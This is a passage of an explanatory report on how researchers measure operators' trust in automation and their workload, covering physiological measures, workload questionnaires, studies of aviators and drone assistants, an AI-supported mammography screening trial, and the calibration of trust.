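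That agreement is encouraging, but it may reflect something other than trust. In one of the eleven studies, De Visser and colleagues found the strongest response when a highly reliable system made an error. A strong signal could therefore mean that a person distrusts the system, or that she trusted it and its mistake surprised her. In studies that changed something other than reliability, such as a partner's strategy in a game, the active areas varied more. Hopko and Mehta suggest that the signals may reflect only the effect of reliability. They also note that the samples were small and the conditions highly controlled.

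One of the eleven studies used a task similar to an air traffic controller's. Participants watched videos of aircraft that might come into conflict, with alerts that were always accurate, and the researchers varied how hard the conflicts were to detect. They recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which shows blood-flow changes deep in the brain. Because this method requires people to lie in a scanner, researchers could not use it in a control room, though they could use EEG there.

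Skin conductance is much easier to record. It rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance goes with higher trust in automation, but that a drop also suggests a lower mental load and less emotional arousal. *Persona-PhysioSync AV* describes a study by Mühl and colleagues in which people travelled the same route with a human driver and an automated one. They reported more trust in the human, and their skin conductance was lower with the human driver. Being driven by a machine for the first time might make anyone tense, though, so the result doesn't show that skin conductance could track an experienced operator's trust in a familiar system.

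Heart rate is also an ambiguous measure of trust. Hopko and Mehta point out that a faster pulse may come from physical effort or anxiety, and neither is necessarily related to the system.

Mental workload is the hardest of these influences to remove because it often changes together with trust. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust in an automated car reported more mental effort than drivers with high trust. They also scanned the road more and, in the first stage of the experiment, had wider pupils. Because pupils widen as workload increases, researchers also use them to measure workload. Wide pupils might therefore indicate low trust, the extra work that low trust creates, or a demanding road. Hopko and Mehta recommend that brain studies control for workload, and the same advice applies to any bodily signal.

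### Do combined measures work better?

If each signal has several causes, combining signals might narrow them down. Researchers usually test this by building a statistical model that estimates people's trust ratings from other data. In *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues started with a single behaviour and added information in steps.

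Fifteen people each carried out twelve simulated spacecraft dockings. Near the end of each docking, an automated system recommended one of two voltage settings, and it was right nine times out of twelve. Participants could accept its advice at once or wait for a gauge to give them a clearer reading of their own. Afterwards they filled in the Jian trust scale. As the researchers expected, longer decisions went with lower trust.

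The team measured how well each model fitted the ratings used to build it (adjusted R²) and how well it predicted ratings that they had held back:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a Q² of 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average rating every time. The researchers left out two people's trust ratings because those ratings hardly varied.

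| Information in the model | Fit (adjusted R²) | Q² for a new trial | Q² for a new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Decision time and events in the task | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| The same, plus background and attitudes | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Decision time and task events, with a baseline for each person | 0.69 | 0.39 | Not applicable |
| The same, with separate effects for each person | 0.78 | 0.22 | Not applicable |

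Decision time alone was almost useless. The most personalised model fitted the data best but predicted new trials poorly, which suggests it reflected chance patterns in each person's data. The third model is the most promising because it worked fairly well even for people outside its training data.

That model would be difficult to use in a control room. Its background information was mainly a questionnaire score for how closely people tend to monitor automation, so the researchers still had to ask people about their attitudes. Another term depended on whether the system's recommendation was correct, which the experimenters knew at once but an air traffic organisation might not find out until much later, and sometimes never would.

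Models with more kinds of data have done better. Rindfuss and colleagues added bodily signals and eye movements, but did not test their model on new people. Another model, designed to work in real time without information about the individual operator, reached a Q² of 0.58 when predicting the trust of people whose data had not been used to build it. This progress comes from simulations of space missions, and nobody has shown that such a model would stay accurate with signallers or controllers.

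People's bodies also respond differently to the same events. *PPTP* (2025), a study of people working with robots, argues that earlier models were fragile because they relied on individual bodily responses without a common measure of performance to compare them with. It combines such a measure with signals from the heart, skin and muscles.

Developers train all these models to reproduce questionnaire ratings, so even with better sensors, a perfect model of the Jian scale would still mix trust with perceived trustworthiness. Sensors are appealing partly because they could reveal rapid changes in trust. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* notes that ratings collected after a task can miss such changes. But researchers who have only one rating per trial cannot check a model's second-by-second estimates, so they cannot tell whether a sudden dip reflects a loss of trust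 or a reaction to something else, such as a noise.

### How does being watched affect operators?

Operators may change their behaviour when they are observed. A signaller might monitor more carefully than usual, or put off making tea. Balfe and colleagues told signallers to ignore the researcher as far as possible. The signallers can't have ignored her completely, since the coding scheme counted conversations with her as quiet time. But one signaller spent 66% of his session on quiet time while she watched, which suggests he wasn't trying to impress her.

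An observer's presence is likely to distort averages more than comparisons between signallers. If every signaller monitored slightly more than usual, the 48% average would be too high, but the ones who monitored most would still stand out. Comparisons would be distorted too if the observer affected some signallers more than others. For example, signallers who distrust ARS and often override it might do so less while being watched if they thought managers disapproved.

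Operators may also change what they tell researchers. Hopko and Mehta warn that workers may answer questions about safety in line with what employers and society expect. A controller who sometimes relies solely on a tool, against her training, may be reluctant to admit it to an ethnographer, but the ethnographer might notice it by watching her over several shifts.

Researchers need operators' informed consent, which is harder to obtain properly at work than in a laboratory. Each of the signallers received an explanation and signed a consent form. Most knew about the study beforehand, but some heard about it only when the researcher arrived, about half an hour before the observation began. Refusing a visitor at your own desk can be awkward. Refusals can also bias the results, because the signallers most worried about scrutiny may be missing from the sample.

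Sensors increase the risk to operators because a record of gaze and heartbeat may reveal tiredness or a medical problem as well as anything about trust, and an employer could use it to question their fitness for duty. Before they agree to be recorded, operators therefore need to know who will see their individual data and whether they can withdraw it. Operators also have less reason to change their behavior to look good if managers receive only group results.

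## How is workload reduction measured?

Workload complicates the measurement of trust because a controller with no attention to spare can look like one who trusts her tool. But organisations also buy decision-support systems to reduce workload. To test whether a system does this, researchers ask operators how hard they worked, test how much capacity they had left, count what they did, or record how their bodies responded. Each method measures only part of the operator's workload.

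### Asking operators how hard they worked

The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland drew on 16 experiments, from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations. They argued that feelings of workload matter in their own right, because people who feel overloaded may act as if they are, even when the task is not demanding.

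NASA's manual has people rate six scales from 0 to 100 after a task. They also go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they picked it. A controller's answers after a busy session might look like this:

| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and searching the task took | 80 | 5 | 400 |
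| Temporal demand | How much time pressure there was | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to perform as she did | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | How stressed, irritated or discouraged she felt | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | How well she thinks she did (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity the task took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 290 | 15 | 970 |

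Her weighted score is 970 / 15, or about 65. Many researchers leave out the weights and average the six ratings, which gives a raw score of 290 / 6, or about 48.

The gap can be just as large in practice. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) reports that seven people's ratings of a chart-reading task gave a weighted average of 65.3 and a raw average of 51.8. Ten other people, who answered only the raw version, averaged 50. Comparing 65.3 with 50 would have suggested a large difference in workload where there was almost none. The paper also quotes Hart's review of 29 comparisons, in which the raw score was sometimes more sensitive than the weighted one, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive, "so it seems you can take your pick". Either version is reasonable, provided researchers use the same one for both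 conditions.

Weights raise a further problem when a tool changes the job. NASA recommends collecting new weights for a distinctly different task, and a controller who now mostly checks suggestions may be doing one. Her score could then change because her weights did, even if all six ratings stayed the same, so it helps to report the ratings separately. The performance scale also needs explaining because it runs from good to poor, which has confused people, according to the manual.

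Rating workload throughout a session shows when the work was hard, which a single score at the end can't. In Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), which UK air traffic researchers developed for simulations, a light flashes every two minutes and the controller presses one of five buttons to give a rating from 1 to 5. According to the guide *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, 1 means she has nothing to do, 3 means she is busy but could keep going, and 5 means she is falling behind and losing track of the traffic.

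The light goes out after 20 seconds, and controllers under heavy pressure tend to ignore it. Missing answers are most likely when workload is highest, so leaving them out of the analysis makes a hard session look easier than it was. Answering can also disturb the work. One EUROCONTROL comparison found that controllers did slightly worse when they answered by keyboard, but not when they answered aloud. In Tattersall and Foord's *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996), people did worse at tracking a moving target while answering by either method. Their ISA ratings agreed with the ratings they gave after the task, their heart rate variability and their tracking errors.

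EUROCONTROL's questionnaire on automation and mental workload, AIM, tries to identify which part of a controller's thinking a tool has made easier, which neither of the previous questionnaires does. It comes from the same project as the SATI trust index. *A Tool for the Assessment of the Impact of Change* (Low, 2004) describes three versions. The longest lists 46 air traffic control tasks, and controllers rate the effort and difficulty of each on seven-point scales. Analysts then average the effort and difficulty ratings separately within nine mental functions, such as planning, decision-making and managing memory. A medium-length version covers one function at a time, and the shortest has one item per function. In the pilot study, the long version at first took controllers nearly half an hour, and the short one eventually took about five minutes.

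In that pilot, controllers handled simulated traffic in which either 50% or 95% of aircraft could exchange digital messages with them. When more aircraft had this capability, workload ratings rose in the eastern sector and fell in the western one. Averaging the two sectors could easily have made the technology appear to have no effect. The controllers said that two training runs had not been enough, so some of the extra work in the east may have come from learning the system.

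### Spare capacity, actions and bodily signals

Researchers can measure spare capacity by giving operators a second task, such as pressing a button whenever they hear a tone. If a controller reacts faster when she has the conflict tool, the tool has probably freed some of her attention. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) explain in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* that reaction times can change even when people do the main task equally well. The test only works if the controller keeps putting the traffic first, so researchers have to check her main work too. An extra task would be hard to justify with live traffic. In simulations, the ISA light also serves as a second task, because the time a controller takes to answer it is a sign of how busy she is.

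Researchers can count an operator's actions without disturbing her. A computer log can show how many instructions a controller gave, how long she spent on the radio, and how many times she opened a window. But it counts a routine descent and the solution to a three-aircraft conflict as one instruction each. Some researchers instead use models that estimate the load from each combination of tasks. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) calculated a load for each of the 192 combinations in its simulator. Such a model gives a novice and an expert the same number for the same combination, because it estimates the demand of the tasks without accounting for the person's capacity.

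Bodily signals can also indicate workload. Harder mental work widens the pupils and usually reduces the variation in time between heartbeats (heart rate variability). Pupils also respond to light. Vogl and colleagues' displays differed in brightness, so they recorded a resting baseline with each one. In Low's pilot, 14 of 18 expected correlations between AIM scores and pupil size were statistically significant, but only 6 of 18 between AIM scores and heart rate variability were.

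Matthews and colleagues looked at four simulation studies that used several sensors. Harder conditions always raised people's workload ratings and changed at least one bodily measure, but not always the same one. Sometimes heart rate variability rose with the demands of the task, and fast brain activity fell, although researchers usually expect it to increase. A change in one bodily signal is therefore weak evidence that a tool has reduced workload.

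### Why do the measures disagree?

A system can remove manual actions but add monitoring. According to *SHAPE*, a summary of the EUROCONTROL project behind AIM, automation can place new demands on thinking and perception even as it takes over tasks. Balfe and colleagues observed railway signallers who spent far more time monitoring than intervening. If an improved version of their automation halved the interventions but was harder to predict, a log would accurately show a large saving, while the signallers would accurately report more mental demand.

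Workload ratings also don't always match performance. Matthews and colleagues list correlations for ten measures of performance on demanding tasks, and people who reported more overall workload did significantly worse on only four of them. One response is to choose the measure that best predicts what matters, such as missed conflicts, rather than look for a single true workload. Another is to treat ratings as a measure of how people see their own state, which is only loosely tied to what their brains are doing. Either way, researchers should choose their main measure before the trial, because if they collect eight and choose afterwards, one will probably show a reduction.

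Vogl and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it can be to interpret several measures together. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once, with automation that could take over some of them. In some runs an extra panel explained what the automation was doing, and in some the automation took over without the aviator's approval. Average TLX scores stayed between 59.9 and 62.2, and neither TLX, ISA, pupil size nor heart rate variability changed significantly. But an analysis that combined ten measures found a difference between the displays, mainly because of scores for multitasking and for watching warning lights. Vogl and colleagues concluded that the extra panel increased workload, although the averages they report for both scores are better with the panel than without it, which suggests the opposite.

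### What does a claim of reduction need?

Suppose twelve controllers average 60 on the TLX without a conflict tool and 52 with it. The drop could reflect a real reduction in workload, but several other things could also cause it.

Each controller should work both with and without the tool, because two separate groups may use the scale differently. The traffic must be equally hard both times, but a controller who sees the same recording twice will remember the conflicts. Researchers can therefore prepare two matched samples of traffic and have half the controllers use the tool with each. They also need to vary the order, called counterbalancing, so that half start with the tool and half without it, because people get used to the simulator and get tired. Two traffic samples and two orders make four combinations, so with twelve controllers, three would do each.

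Controllers have years of practice working without the tool, so a trial after only half an hour's training with it is biased against it. Vogl and colleagues required their aviators to score at least 60% on every task before learning the automation, then gave them a practice run in each condition. Researchers also need to check that operators did the same work equally well with and without the tool. A controller who delays more aircraft when she has the tool may report less workload only because she is handling less traffic.

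Finally, the average reduction needs an interval around it. For *n* operators who each work in both conditions, the usual 95% interval is

average difference ± *t* × (standard deviation of the differences / √*n*)

where *t* is about 2.2 for twelve people. If the twelve controllers' individual differences have a standard deviation of 12 points, the interval around the 8-point reduction runs from about 0.4 to 15.6. The tool probably helps, but it may help so little that nobody would notice.

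Even a well-measured reduction in workload applies only to the traffic in the trial. Managers may use the spare capacity to give each controller more aircraft, and Low warns that this leaves controllers less time and attention for emergencies.

### Peaks, colleagues and quiet shifts

A tool can lower average workload but raise its peaks. Suppose a controller gives ten ISA ratings of 3 without the tool. With it, she gives eight ratings of 2 and two of 5, because the tool handles routine conflicts well but produces a burst of warnings in bad weather. Her average falls from 3 to 2.6, but she spends a fifth of the session overloaded. The ISA guide recommends using the maximum rather than the average, partly because simulations often start and end with little traffic. One high rating may be a slip, so it also helps to report how much of the session each controller spent at 4 or 5.

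A tool can also shift work to someone else. Many sectors have one controller who talks to the pilots and another who plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. If the tool sends its suggestions to the planner to check, the first controller's workload may fall while the planner's rises by more. A trial that measured only the first controller would then show a reduction, even though the pair's total workload had risen. Simulations often have ISA buttons at every position, so it is easy to measure workload across the whole team and in neighbouring sectors.

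Low workload is also a hazard, because operators with too little to do can get bored and miss things, and may lose skills they no longer practise. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), a US review of human factors in air traffic control, therefore examines workload together with vigilance, on a continuum from low to high. Reducing workload is an improvement only where operators had too much to do. A tool that takes a controller from 5 to 3 on the ISA scale has relieved her, but one that takes her from 3 to 1 may have left her bored and slow to notice a problem.

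### A recent test with a drone assistant

Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, tested an AI assistant for people who supervise drones after a disaster. Seven participants monitored a simulated mission with the standard displays and again with the assistant, which interpreted events and suggested what to do. They had about five minutes of training and five minutes of the task. Afterwards they rated both conditions from 1 to 5 on three of the six TLX scales.

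| Scale | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| Effort | 2.43 | 1.43 |
| Frustration | 2.86 | 1.86 |

The same people worked in both conditions, which is an important strength of the study. All three averages also fell by roughly a point, a large change on a five-point scale.

However, Saha and colleagues do not report which condition came first. If everyone started without the assistant, practice alone could have made the second run feel easier, especially after so little training. They also give no confidence intervals. If we guess that the individual changes in mental demand had a standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval would run from a fall of 1.8 points to a very slight rise. Participants could also tell which condition the researchers had built, which may have influenced their ratings.

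Saha and colleagues left out the time pressure scale because they considered time pressure constant across the two conditions. However, responders work against the clock, and an assistant that gives them more to read could easily change that pressure. Mental demand was already below the middle of the scale without the assistant, so the mission may have been too easy to show whether the assistant would help when several casualties need attention at once. The study reports no measure of task performance, so readers can't tell whether participants worked more efficiently or just paid less attention.

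Saha and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and advise caution. They also conclude that such assistance can make these missions more effective, but the ratings can't show this. The results support only the narrower claim that seven people found a short simulated mission less demanding with the assistant than without it. That is enough reason to run a larger trial with trained responders and harder missions.

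## Does a fall in workload show that operators trust the system?

If a conflict tool makes a controller's work easier, this may be a sign that she trusts it. A controller who checks every suggestion thoroughly still does most of the work she did before and also has to read the suggestions, so she saves little effort. If she saves a lot, she is probably accepting some suggestions unchecked. An organisation that already measures workload could therefore learn something about trust without collecting more data.

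An invented example shows how the inference would work. Suppose a controller takes 60 seconds to resolve a routine conflict by herself. With the tool, she takes 10 seconds to read its suggestion and, if she decides to check it, another 45 seconds to do so. If she checks a share *v* of the suggestions, her average saving per conflict is

time saved = 60 − (10 + 45*v*) = 50 − 45*v* seconds

She saves 50 seconds per suggestion if she never checks and 5 if she always does. If her average saving is 25 seconds, the share she checks, *v*, is 25/45, or about 0.56, so she accepts roughly 44% of the suggestions unchecked.

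This estimate depends heavily on how long a check takes. If a check takes 30 seconds, the same saving implies that she checks 83% of suggestions, and if it takes 60 seconds, only 42%. The formula also assumes that she never rejects a suggestion. If she rejects one in ten after checking it and then solves the conflict from scratch, this adds an average of 6 seconds per conflict. A saving of 25 seconds would then imply that she checks 42% of suggestions rather than 56%.

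The formula also doesn't allow for partial checks. A controller who spent 25 seconds partly checking every suggestion would save as much time as one who fully checked 56% of them.

Even an accurate value of *v* would measure verification, which depends on rules and time pressure as well as trust. Saving time is also not the same as reducing workload, because a controller who saves 25 seconds per conflict may use that time to worry about the suggestion she has just accepted.

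### Do people whose workload falls check less?

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded both workload and the checking of an aid's diagnoses in the same experiment. They asked 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule and deal with its faults. After a 40-minute block without help, three groups worked with an automated aid for three blocks, while a fourth group continued by hand. One aid only diagnosed each fault, another also listed what to do, and the most automated one carried out the necessary actions once the student had confirmed its diagnosis. To check a diagnosis, students had to click on particular readings, so the researchers could count how many of the necessary readings students opened.

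Workload ratings fell in all four groups, including the one without an aid, presumably because of practice. They fell most with the most automated aid. Its users also identified faults fastest, taking 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for users of the other two aids.

Students in all three groups opened about the same share of the necessary readings, 93.5% on average, even though workload fell most for those with the most automated aid. Over time, the students stopped opening some readings that were useful but not essential. The most automated aid did work that the other students had to do themselves, which could explain much of the extra fall in workload.

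The inference had some support, however. Students with the most automated aid spent less time checking than those whose aid gave only a diagnosis. For the most complex faults, they also skipped more of the steps needed to confirm the diagnosis.

Near the end, each aid gave one wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to detect the error, but students who followed the diagnosis had spent less time on each reading than those who caught the error. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". These eleven would have seemed careful from a log of completed checks.

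The students whose workload had fallen most were no more likely than the others to accept the wrong diagnosis. Five of the 14 did so, compared with six and seven in the other two groups. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but they don't support the idea that the students whose workload falls most are the least careful.

### Automation that helps without making the work feel easier

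If low workload were a sign of trust, we would expect operators who relied more on automation to report less workload. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested this with 17 US Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. The aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications at the same time.

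Aviators could switch on automation for each task themselves or accept a prompt, which appeared when their performance dropped below a set level. They each did four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with 90%. They rated their workload several times during each trial and filled in the Jian trust scale afterwards. Before the first trial, they answered a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation.

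Aviators did better when they used the automation more, with task scores an average of 1.06 points higher for each 10% increase in use. But their workload ratings showed almost no relationship with use (p = 0.96).

Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it worked well, like the controller in the invented example who checks nearly everything and saves only five seconds. This is plausible, but the researchers could not confirm it because they did not include their eye-tracking data in the analysis. The aviators may instead have used the attention they saved to do their other tasks better. Their scores would then rise while they worked as hard as before, and the flat workload ratings would not show whether they trusted the automation.

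The two trust questionnaires also failed to predict how long aviators left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they accepted prompts. Aviators used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%.

Task type made a clearer difference. Across the 68 trials, aviators themselves switched on the automation for resource management in 59 and for tracking in 51, but for communications in only 25 and for system monitoring in 24. Resource management and tracking need continuous attention, so aviators had good reason to automate them regardless of how much they trusted the automation.

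Aviators were more likely to accept prompts when their workload was higher, perhaps because busy people need the help. The average workload rating was 20.78 where they accepted prompts and 15.85 where they did not. If researchers had treated low workload as a sign of trust, they would have picked out the occasions when aviators were more likely to reject the prompts.

With 17 people and about 20 minutes of work each, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction in workload. Five-minute trials also give people little time to get used to leaving automation alone. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both versions good enough to use. If so, a larger difference in reliability might have changed their behaviour.

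### Why do studies of trust and workload disagree?

The results of two experiments published in 2026 appear to conflict on whether trust goes with low workload. In García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues' *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026), 20 people in Bristol moved a robot arm in Genoa over a surface, as an operator might when taking swabs at a nuclear site. They used a joystick, a touchscreen and a mode in which one click made the robot complete the whole movement by itself.

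Average scores on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire were 52 with the joystick, 43 with the touchscreen and 31 with the one-click mode. People with higher trust also had lower mental load, with a correlation of −0.49. Taken at face value, this means trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in load.

But the researchers used a statistical model to infer the trust figures in this correlation from people's performance and bodily signals, not from ratings. They calculated mental load from skin conductance, blinking and facial temperature. If the two measures share some of these signals, part of the correlation comes from how the researchers constructed the measures.

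Differences between the three modes also fit the inference poorly. The model's estimate of trust was slightly higher for the joystick than for the touchscreen, even though the joystick was more demanding. The average workload score was another 12 points lower in the one-click mode than with the touchscreen, but the estimate of trust rose so little that there may have been no real increase. People had almost nothing to do in the one-click mode, so their workload was bound to be low. García Cárdenas and colleagues included it as a lower limit for comparison, not as a practical way to do the job.

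In Singh, Sanchez and colleagues' *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), 19 people worked on tasks much like the aviators', and an automated agent decided when to take over a task. Everyone had one 52-minute session with an agent that followed fixed rules, and another with one of two agents that had learned from earlier participants' data. Only one of those two kept adapting to the person using it during the session.

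People rated trust and workload from 1 to 5 after each 7.5-minute period. At the end of the session, they filled in the NASA-TLX and a trust questionnaire.

| Measure | Rule-based agent | Learned agent | Adapting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the session (1–5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| Workload during the session (1–5) | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
| "The AI works reliably", afterwards (1–5) | 3.52 | 3.11 | 3.90 |
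| "I trust the AI", afterwards (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.33 | 3.40 |
| NASA-TLX score, afterwards (0–100) | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |

In questionnaires afterwards, people rated the adapting agent as the most reliable but also reported the highest workload with it. Singh and colleagues conclude that more capable and trusted AI may increase workload, possibly because people have to monitor and interpret more complex behaviour.

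In the ratings from during the session, by contrast, people trusted the learned agent most and reported the least workload with it, roughly as the inference would predict. But even these ratings aren't consistent, because people trusted the adapting agent slightly more than the rule-based one and also reported more workload with it.

Some of the conflict comes from treating perceived reliability as trust. Ratings for "I trust the AI" were nearly identical for the three agents, so the supposed trade-off between trust and workload is mostly between perceived reliability and workload. The timing of the questionnaires may also matter, because every session ended with an overload period that was probably fresh in people's minds when they answered.

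Chance could also explain much of the difference in workload, since only about half of the participants used each learned agent. If nine people used one and ten used the other, the 95% interval for the difference in their NASA-TLX scores would run from about −2 to 21 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the agent that looked more reliable was harder work to use, but it does show that researchers could have reported either a positive or a negative link between trust and workload, depending on which ratings they used.

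### Three reasons why workload might fall

Workload can fall because operators have good reason to trust a system, because they accept its output carelessly, or because someone has redesigned the job to leave them less to do. Workload ratings can be the same in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence to identify the cause.

| Reason for the fall | What the operator does | What researchers could look for |
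|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Leaves sound output alone and checks where the system is weak | She catches most of the errors that she had the means to catch |
| Careless acceptance | Accepts output without considering whether this case needs a check | Errors get through even when they were easy to spot |
| Work removed by design | Never receives some of the work | The saving follows from the procedure, whatever she thinks of the system |

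Suppose two controllers each receive 100 suggestions, four of which are wrong. Both fully check 56 and save 25 seconds per conflict. One knows where the tool is weak, so the 56 she checks include all four wrong suggestions. The other chooses which to check at random, so he catches about two of the four on average. Since their time savings and the number of checks in the log are the same, researchers have to know which suggestions were wrong to tell the two controllers apart.

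Before researchers call a controller careless, they should also find out whether she had time to check and whether checking would have revealed the error.

### A fall in workload that was built into the procedure

A trial of breast cancer screening shows how workload can fall without any change in operators' trust. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI support.

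Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the standard group, a reduction of 44.2% between groups of almost the same size.

Nearly all of this reduction follows from the trial's rules. The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. This gives an expected average of

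0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per examination

Compared with two readings per examination, that is a 45% reduction. Anyone could have predicted the result to within about a percentage point before the radiologists read any examinations. The 16 radiologists could have distrusted the system completely and still produced nearly the same figure, because the screening procedure, not the radiologists, relied on the AI to determine how many people would read each examination.

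The radiologists' trust could still have affected how they worked. They could see the risk scores while reading, though they were told to reveal the system's marks on suspicious areas only at the end. A radiologist who trusted a low score might have read that examination faster. But Hernström and colleagues defined workload as the number of readings and consensus meetings, so their figure would not reflect faster reading or how tiring the work felt.

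The trial's medical results help show whether the screening programme could safely rely on the system in this way. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and false positives did not rise significantly.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with standard screening, and the whole interval is below that limit. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening did not lead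 to an unacceptably higher rate of interval cancers, but it does not prove that it reduced them.

Screening with AI support also detected a larger share of the cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups. These results are strong evidence that the arrangement as a whole worked well. They are little help in judging whether individual radiologists trusted the AI system too much or too little, since good results could come from the system, the radiologists' own judgement or the way the procedure combined them.

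A 44% fall in readings is also much smaller as a share of radiologists' total work. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates the effect of replacing one of the two readers with AI throughout Norway's screening programme. The number of readings would halve, but reading takes only about 9% of radiologists' working time at the country's breast centres. The change would therefore save about 4.5% of their total workload, equivalent to the work of 3.3 full-time radiologists nationwide.

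Hovda and colleagues calculated that if the share of women called back for follow-up examinations rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take more time than AI had saved. The size of this effect depends on their assumption that each assessment takes a radiologist an hour. In MASAI, the number of women called back rose only from 1,027 to 1,110, and the difference in rates was not statistically significant.

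### What happens when automation does more of the work?

MASAI compared one level of AI support with none. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, including the one with the life-support system. A system counted as more automated if it did more at a given stage of a task or helped with a later stage. For example, a tool that recommends a turn is more automated than one that only warns of a conflict, but less automated than one that also sends the instruction to the aircraft.

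The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if results always rise with automation, −1 if they always fall, and around 0 if they show no consistent direction.

| Measure | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Workload ratings | −0.24 |
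| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | −0.34 |

More automation clearly improved performance when the automation worked, but its effect on workload was less certain. Across the 12 experiments with workload ratings, workload fell as automation increased in six, had no relationship to it in four, and rose strongly in two. The overall result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

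People also tended to do worse after a failure if the automation had been doing more for them. The pattern was stronger in the six experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also helped to choose an action. In these experiments, tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it failed. These figures are less reliable than the main findings because they come from a small subset that the researchers chose after seeing the overall results. They still suggest that conflict tools that recommend solutions need more testing than tools that only give warnings.

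The meta-analysis did not measure trust, so this pattern does not show that lighter work makes people trust automation too much. People can do badly after a failure for other reasons. A controller who lets a tool choose her solutions may doubt it and check every one. When it stops working, she may still be slow to take over because she has not been forming her own plan for the traffic.

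## Does trust match the system's actual reliability?

A controller may be right to trust her conflict tool completely. To find out whether she trusts it too much, researchers have to measure both her trust and the tool's reliability, and then find a way to compare the two.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See draw calibration as a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. The diagonal represents perfect calibration, where trust matches capability. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust.

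Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. Suppose a conflict tool is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 75% in storms, and a controller always trusts it as if it were right 85% of the time. If half her shifts are stormy, her trust is well calibrated on average. But her trust has no resolution because it doesn't change with the weather, so it is too low in clear weather and too high in storms.

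Specificity is how closely trust follows the reliability of each part of a system, or changes in reliability over time. A controller has high functional specificity if she trusts the tool's warnings but doubts its suggestions because the warnings are more reliable. She has high temporal specificity if her trust drops within minutes when the radar data deteriorate and recovers when they improve.

In several studies that Lee and See cite, some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while other people's changed relatively little. A group average can therefore suggest a moderate resolution that few members have.

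Researchers have used "calibration" in more than one sense from early on. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the difference to two papers from 1994. Bauhs and Cooke used the term for the relation between people's reliance and the system's reliability, while Lee and Moray used it for the relation between people's trust and the system's capability. Trust ratings and reliance often do not match, so an operator can be well calibrated in one sense and badly calibrated in the other.

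### Why can't we subtract a rating from a reliability?

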